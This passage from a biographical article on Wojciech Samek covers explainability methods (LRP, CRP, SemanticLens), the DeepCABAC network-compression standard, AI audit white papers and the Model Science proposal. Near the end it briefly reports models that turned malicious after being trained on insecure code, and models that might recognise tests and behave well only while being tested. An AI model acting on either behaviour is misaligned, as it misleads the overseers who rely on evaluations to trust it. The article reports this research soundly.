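LRP heatmaps are a poor basis for an audit if they do not faithfully describe the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple check for explanation methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmaps should change, but those from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, barely did. Those methods mostly traced edges in the image, whatever the network had learned.

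Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) extended the criticism to LRP in *When Explanations Lie*. They examined eight methods that send modified signals back through a network and reported that only one, DeepLIFT, still depended properly on the later layers. They explained this mathematically for rules that ignore negative contributions. Such rules repeatedly mix positive shares, which gradually erases the differences between starting points.

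A small invented network illustrates this. Each layer has a left and a right neuron, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% to the other side. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two, and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6 to 50.4. The two heatmaps are nearly identical even though they explain opposite outputs.

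Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Samek, Lapuschkin, Montavon and Müller, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). They pointed out that the randomisation test ranked methods differently from tests that measure the effect of removing parts of the image, and gave two reasons to distrust it. First, a useless heatmap of random noise can score very well, because it changes completely each time. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact. Neurons there that were strongly active remain so, and will probably still strongly influence the new output, so even a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

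The reply gives strong reasons not to rank methods by this test alone, but the mathematical problem remains for LRP rules that count only positive contributions. The basic rule avoids that problem by keeping negative contributions, but it has the instability described above. Because the rules have different weaknesses, anyone relying on an LRP heatmap needs to know which ones produced it.

Another approach is to build a task where researchers know which parts of the image matter. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) did this in *CLEVR-XAI*, using computer-generated scenes of simple objects and questions about them. An explanation should mark the objects that the question concerns. The researchers compared ten methods, and some results contradicted earlier rankings. The test assumes that a network with the right answer looked at the right objects. To make this more likely, the researchers used an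 accurate network, but Clever Hans models can also answer correctly while relying on the wrong parts of an image.

### From heatmaps to individual neurons

A heatmap can show that a network relied on a bird's head, but not whether it responded to the colour, the shape or the eye. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues addressed this with concept relevance propagation (CRP) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023). CRP restricts LRP's backward pass to a chosen neuron or group of neurons, which isolates their part of the explanation. It then finds other images in which the same neurons mattered most, so a person can see what those images have in common. Fraunhofer HHI reports that researchers used CRP to compare what a network had learned about Alzheimer's disease from brain scans with the brain regions already known to be linked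 to the disease.

With CRP, a person still has to interpret the neurons, and large networks have far too many to do this by hand. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated much of this work with SemanticLens, which they presented in *Mechanistic Understanding and Validation of Large AI Models with SemanticLens*. For each neuron, the system collects the image sections that activate it most strongly. It passes them to a second network, such as CLIP, which represents images and text as lists of numbers in a shared space. The system then averages the lists for these image sections to describe the neuron. Users can search for neurons by typing a word, compare two networks, or label neurons automatically. The system also uses LRP to calculate how much each neuron contributed to a decision.

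The main medical test of SemanticLens used a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, irregular borders, uneven colour, large diameter and change over time. SemanticLens found neurons that matched some of these signs. It also found neurons that responded to irrelevant things in the photos, such as plasters and rulers, and traced these responses to the training images that caused them. The researchers could then make the network less dependent on these cues.

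Samek compares the aim to checking an Airbus, whose engineers know the function of every part. The results support using SemanticLens to find suspicious neurons that a person should then check, but Fraunhofer HHI's claim that it closes this gap between aircraft and AI models is too strong. The descriptions depend on a second neural network that may misunderstand an image, and ordinary CLIP has limited medical knowledge, so the melanoma test used a version adapted to skin images. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and an average can describe them badly.

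### Collaborators and edited books

A small group did most of this work. Müller, Samek's doctoral supervisor, has continued to write papers with him on both brain signals and explainability. Montavon contributed much of the theory, including deep Taylor decomposition, and worked with Samek and Müller on extending explanations to clustering and other learning without labels. The three also wrote *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for the journal *Digital Signal Processing*. BIFOLD reported that the journal gave them its Best Paper Prize in 2022. The prize was most likely for that article.

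Lapuschkin has been Samek's closest partner in turning theory into tools. Besides developing LRP, SpRAy and CRP, they released an LRP software package in 2016 with Binder, Montavon and Müller. Binder, who co-wrote the early image papers with Samek, kept working with him after moving to Singapore. With Müller, Klauschen and others, they applied LRP to microscope images of tumours. In this work, Hägele and colleagues used heatmaps to find and reduce biases in the training data.

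Wiegand's connection began with HHI. In 2018 he, Samek and Müller published an introduction to explainable AI in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union. Wiegand also co-authored the papers on CRP and SemanticLens, and his BIFOLD profile, *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wiegand*, lists further work with Samek and Lapuschkin up to June 2026.

Samek has also co-edited two books on the subject. He edited *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019) with Montavon, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen and Müller, and co-wrote four of its chapters, including an overview of LRP. He edited *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022) with Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Ruth Fong, Taesup Moon and Müller. That book grew out of a workshop at a 2020 machine learning conference, according to BIFOLD's *Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Mueller Published new book on XAI*. It focuses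 more on using explanations, and one of Samek's three chapters describes using them to decide how to compress a network.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Much of the explainability group's work is now on language models. These models depend on attention, which multiplies signals together to determine which words should influence one another, and LRP's original rules did not handle this well. Achtibat and colleagues proposed new rules for it in *AttnLRP* (2024). In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (2025), Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues used LRP to identify low-relevance weights that could be removed from language models with little loss of performance. By comparing relevance on ordinary and toxic text, they also removed parts that contributed mainly to toxic output.

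In *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues (2025) use explanations to guide a model as it writes. At each step, the method chooses from several likely next words the one that depends most on a selected part of the input, such as the user's instruction. This made models follow instructions more reliably, but computing the explanations takes extra time.

Fraunhofer HHI's publication list continues in this direction in 2026 with *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, a paper on internal signals that make a language model carry out a particular task. The list also includes medical work, such as predicting how long patients with neuroendocrine tumours will live after radionuclide therapy without their disease getting worse. In January 2026, Anders, Neumann and colleagues published *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, which presents programs for computing heatmaps, grouping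 them and browsing the results. Other researchers can use these programs to run the kind of audit that found the marked horse photos.

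## The TU Berlin professorship, BIFOLD, and editorial and advisory work

Samek became Professor of Machine Learning and Communications at TU Berlin on 1 May 2022 and stayed on as head of HHI's AI department. In a BIFOLD interview from a few days earlier, *I want to move beyond purely ‘Explaining’ AI*, he named three areas he wanted to develop: the explainability and trustworthiness of AI, the compression of neural networks, and federated learning.

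The interview's title comes from his plans for the first area. He wanted to use explanations to make models more robust, and eventually to build checks on models from those explanations. His job title includes the word "communications" because of the other two areas, since a network sent over a phone connection has to be small.

Samek also told BIFOLD that he was planning a course on machine learning and communications, with a lab where students would run federated learning on many connected devices. He said he would like to teach explainable and trustworthy AI too, and he has since taught more on this second subject. His Fraunhofer HHI page lists one seminar called Machine Learning & Communications, in summer 2023. From winter 2023/24 to winter 2025/26, it lists a two-part lecture, with Responsible Artificial Intelligence 1 each winter and Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2 each summer.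 He had earlier given the lecture Cognitive Algorithms at TU Berlin every term from winter 2015/16 to summer 2018.

Samek has been involved with BIFOLD since 2014, first through the Berlin Big Data Center, one of two earlier projects from which BIFOLD grew. The other was the Berlin Center for Machine Learning. *DeepCABAC* (Wiedemann, Kirchhoffer and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges funding through both projects for a compression method that Samek helped to develop.

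BIFOLD called Samek a principal investigator in December 2020 and a Fellow by March 2021. Its profiles do not define the title "Fellow". Thomas Wiegand is also a Fellow, and both men combine a TU Berlin professorship with a leading post at HHI. The title most likely refers to a senior BIFOLD researcher who also runs research elsewhere.

### DeepCABAC and the standard for neural network coding

DeepCABAC applies HHI's experience with video to neural networks. CABAC (context-based adaptive binary arithmetic coding) is the part of the H.264 video standard that packs numbers into as few bits as possible. Detlev Marpe, Heiko Schwarz and Wiegand described it in 2003, and all three later worked on DeepCABAC with Samek.

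The method first rounds the weights, a step called quantization. It allows only evenly spaced values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so that it can store each weight as a small whole number. Simple rounding would pick the nearest allowed value. DeepCABAC also considers how many bits each value would need, and picks the value q with the lowest cost:

cost = F(w − q)² + λL

Here w is the original weight, L is the number of bits needed to store q, and λ sets how much saving space matters. F measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a change in that weight. In this invented example, w is 0.16, F is 1 and λ is 0.002:

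| Allowed value | Squared error | Bits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 6 | 0.0136 |
| 0.1 | 0.0036 | 4 | 0.0116 |
| 0 | 0.0256 | 1 | 0.0276 |

The nearest value is 0.2, but DeepCABAC chooses 0.1 because doing so saves two bits and adds only a small error. If the weight were ten times as sensitive (F = 10), it would choose 0.2. Estimating F takes a lot of computation, so a second version of the method sets F to 1 for every weight and instead uses the computation to find a good spacing between the allowed values.

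The second step, entropy coding, gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. DeepCABAC turns each whole number into a series of yes-or-no answers. It first records whether the number is different from zero, then whether it is negative, then whether its size is greater than 1. A zero needs only the first answer, which suits neural networks because their weights cluster around zero. In the paper's example, 1 becomes 100 and −4 becomes 111101.

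For most of these answers, the coder estimates the probability of a yes, starting at 50% and adjusting as it goes. An answer with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a zero with an estimated probability of 90% takes only 0.15 bits. An answer can take a fraction of a bit because arithmetic coding converts a long series of answers into one number. The decoder makes the same adjustments as it reads, so the file does not need to include a table of probabilities.

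The running estimates also exploit similarities between neighbouring weights. In one test, CABAC needed 2.07 bits per weight, while a code based only on the overall frequency of each value would have needed at least 2.20.

Finally, DeepCABAC rebuilds the network and, without retraining it, measures its accuracy. It repeats the process with other spacings and other values of λ until it finds a good balance between accuracy and size.

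Wiedemann and colleagues tested the method on six image classifiers. They also tested versions that they had first made sparse, which means setting many weights to zero. These are the best results for four of the networks:

| Network | Original size | Compressed | Sparse, then compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 553 MB | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet50 | 102 MB | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| MobileNet-v1 | 17 MB | 21.4% | 12.9% |
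| LeNet5 | 1.7 MB | 2.5% | 0.9% |

The paper's headline result is that VGG16 shrank by a factor of 63.6, to 8.7 MB, "with no loss of accuracy". That is true of compressing the sparse version, whose accuracy stayed at 69.43%. The original network had 69.94%, so making it sparse had already lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Without that step, DeepCABAC shrank VGG16 by a factor of about 25.

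On average, DeepCABAC shrank the ordinary networks by a factor of 18.9 and the sparse ones by 50.6. LeNet5, a tiny network for reading handwritten digits, raises both averages. The next best method, a weighted version of the Lloyd algorithm, reached 13.6 and 47.3, and did better than DeepCABAC on two of the sparse networks. DeepCABAC's advantage was therefore clear for ordinary networks but small for sparse ones. MobileNet shrank least, probably because its designers had already made it compact for phones.

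By January 2019 the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), which develops video standards, had called for proposals on compressing neural networks. DeepCABAC became part of the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 15938-17. Fraunhofer HHI's *Neural Network Coding* calls the standard NNC, while *Overview of the Neural Network Compression and Representation (NNR) Standard* (2022) calls it NNR. Samek's interview calls it "MPEG-7 NNR", and his biographies call it "MPEG-17 NNC". The standard is part 17 of ISO/IEC 15938, the MPEG-7 family, so "MPEG-17" is probably a slip that merges the two numbers.

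The international standards bodies ISO and IEC approved the first edition of the standard in August 2022, according to the German science news service idw. The second edition followed in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Compression of neural networks for multimedia content description and analysis* (2024) lists only DeepCABAC for entropy coding. The German standards body DIN records that a new project under the same number began on 24 July 2026.

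Two HHI groups, one for efficient deep learning and one for video coding, contributed much of the standard's core. Samek told BIFOLD that his work with Wiegand had considerably influenced the standard. Fraunhofer HHI reports that it can compress networks to less than 5% of their size without loss of accuracy. The 2019 results suggest that reaching this figure depends heavily on the network, but those tests did not use all of the standard's tools.

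The second edition can also compress updates to a network. Federated learning needs this because devices keep their data and repeatedly exchange changes to a shared model. *Robust and Communication-Efficient Federated Learning from Non-IID Data* (Sattler, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2019) presented a compression method for these updates that clearly outperformed the common Federated Averaging method when the devices held different kinds of data.

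### Editorial roles, boards and awards

Older biographies of Samek, including BIFOLD's, still present some editorial roles as current after they have ended. Fraunhofer HHI gives these dates:

| Role | Journal or conference | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Senior editor | *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* (TNNLS) | 2022–2024 |
| Associate editor | TNNLS, *Pattern Recognition*, *Digital Signal Processing*, *PLOS ONE* | 2017–2025 |
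| Area chair | NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) | 2023–2025 |
| Area chair | ICML | 2024, 2025 |
| Area chair | NAACL | 2021 |
| Program chair | IEEE MLSP | 2023 |

The dates for the four associate editorships cover the whole group, so he may have served for less time at some of the journals. Area chairs oversee the reviews of a batch of conference papers and recommend which to accept.

In 2019 Samek also co-edited a special issue of the journal *Entropy* with Sergio Cruces and Rubén Martín-Clemente, who had led the independent test of Samek's divergence methods.

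Samek sits on the scientific advisory boards of the IDEAS Research Institute and the Center for Credible Artificial Intelligence, both in Warsaw, and of the Center of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence, most likely the centre of that name at AGH University in Kraków. He also gave guest lectures on explainable AI at Warsaw University of Technology in 2023/24 and an inauguration lecture there, in Polish, in 2024.

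He is on the executive boards of two German graduate schools, HEIBRiDS for data science and ELIZA for AI. He is also a member of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's national expert platform for AI.

Several of Samek's awards are for individual papers. Besides the *Digital Signal Processing* prize, they include the 2020 *Pattern Recognition* Best Paper Award and the 2025 Best Paper Award of the IEEE Signal Processing Society, the latter for a paper on using neural networks to assess image quality. In January 2026, BIFOLD announced that a paper he co-wrote on the future of explainable AI had won the 2025 *Information Fusion* Best Paper Award. Samek and Müller were on the 2025 Highly Cited Researchers list.

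### How to audit an AI system

Samek's main contribution to the debate on regulating AI is two white papers on auditing AI. HHI published them with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the TÜV Association, whose members inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants. Samek was HHI's contact for both. Each lists more than 20 authors alphabetically, so it is unclear which parts he wrote.

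In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) explain why ordinary software audits are not enough for neural networks. Inspectors can test only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Mathematical proofs that a network behaves correctly work only under narrow conditions and do not scale to large networks. No known combination of defences reliably stops attackers who adapt to it, and stronger defences can reduce accuracy.

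They recommend starting with a few safety-critical uses and choosing conditions that make each task easier to secure. The lessons should go into audit tools that inspectors can reuse elsewhere, and then into technical guidelines and standards. They write that a risk analysis might lead to a complete ban on AI for some critical uses.

The white paper also discusses what to do if nobody can guarantee that a system will always work. One option is to accept AI that outperforms people or existing technology, after multiplying the cost of a failure by its probability. A failure that costs €1 million once in 100,000 uses is then as serious as one that costs €1,000 once in 100 uses. But the group warns against relying on averages, because a system that detects skin cancer better than doctors overall may still do much worse for Black patients.

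In *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues tried to measure how much progress had been made in auditing AI. The European Commission had published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and they expected it to start applying within two to three years. Its requirements were too general for an inspector to check directly, so someone had to work out the technical details.

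They proposed a table called the Certification Readiness Matrix. Its rows are the stages of a system's life, from planning to operation, and its columns are seven qualities:

- security against attacks
- safety
- performance
- robustness to unfamiliar inputs
- interpretability
- traceability
- risk management

Each cell gets a score from 0 (no audit possible) to 10 (full audit possible). The first version used the highest score each cell received across ten workshop talks. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because inspectors could draw on existing audits. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most further work, and the authors did not expect full auditability in the near future.

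The scores were the authors' rough estimates, based on their own experience. Taking the highest one also makes the picture optimistic, since one well-studied application can raise a cell's score. Bias, privacy and human oversight were outside the paper's scope.

The group hoped to have proper scoring rules within a year. In June 2023, BSI was still presenting the matrix, which by then had extra dimensions such as the conditions of each use (BSI, 2023). In its slides, BSI described audit methods as missing or not yet practical enough.

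Samek was lead author of a June 2025 white paper for Plattform Lernende Systeme on explainable AI. According to BIFOLD, the paper's guiding question is "Who should be told what, how and for what purpose?" For example, a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis needs a different explanation from an engineer looking for a fault.

### Model Science

Samek's broadest public position is that researchers should study existing models more closely instead of concentrating on building new ones. He first argued this with the Polish computer scientist Przemysław Biecek in *Model Science* (2025). Data science mainly studies data, whereas Biecek and Samek wanted a field that mainly studies trained models and uses data, including artificial data, to probe them.

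Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), with Samek as the last of six authors, develop the idea further in *The Case for Model Science*. They accept that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have driven progress. But a Clever Hans model can also score highly. For instance, systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays often relied on signs of the hospital, such as medical devices.

The authors divide the proposed field into four parts:

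| Part | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Does the model work reliably where people use it? | Benchmarks, audits, deliberate attempts to make it fail |
| Explore | How does it reach its outputs? | Explanation methods such as LRP |
| Steer | How can people change its behaviour without retraining it? | Removing dangerous knowledge |
| Refine | How does training affect its behaviour? | Studying the side effects of further training |

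One such side effect appeared when other researchers trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

Under "Explore", the authors draw on a distinction from a 2024 paper by Biecek and Samek, *Explain to Question not to Justify*, between explanations that justify a decision to the people it affects and those that help researchers find errors in a model or learn from it. As the title makes clear, Biecek and Samek wanted to encourage the second use.

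The 2026 paper also calls for in-depth studies of individual models. A precedent in neuroscience is the study of the patient H.M., which lasted more than 50 years and revealed the role of the hippocampus in memory. The paper argues that journals and conferences should value such studies as highly as papers on new methods. It also recommends collecting findings in a shared catalogue that no single AI company controls, with a procedure for handling dangerous vulnerabilities.

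*Modelpedia* (Bernat, Płudowski and colleagues, 2026), which Samek also co-authored, presents a first prototype of the catalogue. The prototype uses language models to extract findings from published papers and groups them by the model studied. This is much faster than manual collection, but extraction errors could end up in the catalogue. Because it relies on papers, the prototype also misses findings that, according to Biecek and colleagues, remain in blog posts and internal documents.

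The 2026 paper also responds to the objection that thorough testing might make AI safe enough even if nobody understands how it works. The authors reply that testers can cover only the situations they anticipate. They add that tests alone cannot distinguish a "genuinely aligned" model, which really behaves as people intend, from one that has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them.

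This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but it does not show that explanation methods can distinguish the two models. According to the same paper, different methods can give contradictory explanations of one model, and researchers usually have no correct answer to check them against.

The argument about models that recognise tests is also the closest the paper comes to the risks of advanced AI. It contains no estimate of how likely people are to lose control of such systems, or view on whether companies should slow their development. The two audit white papers focus on more immediate problems, such as attacks, unreliable performance and the lack of usable inspection methods. Samek's press list includes German headlines that translate as "The machines need supervision" and "Making AI safe is a more complex problem". These fit his interest in oversight, but editors usually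 write headlines, so they are weak evidence of which rules he would support.
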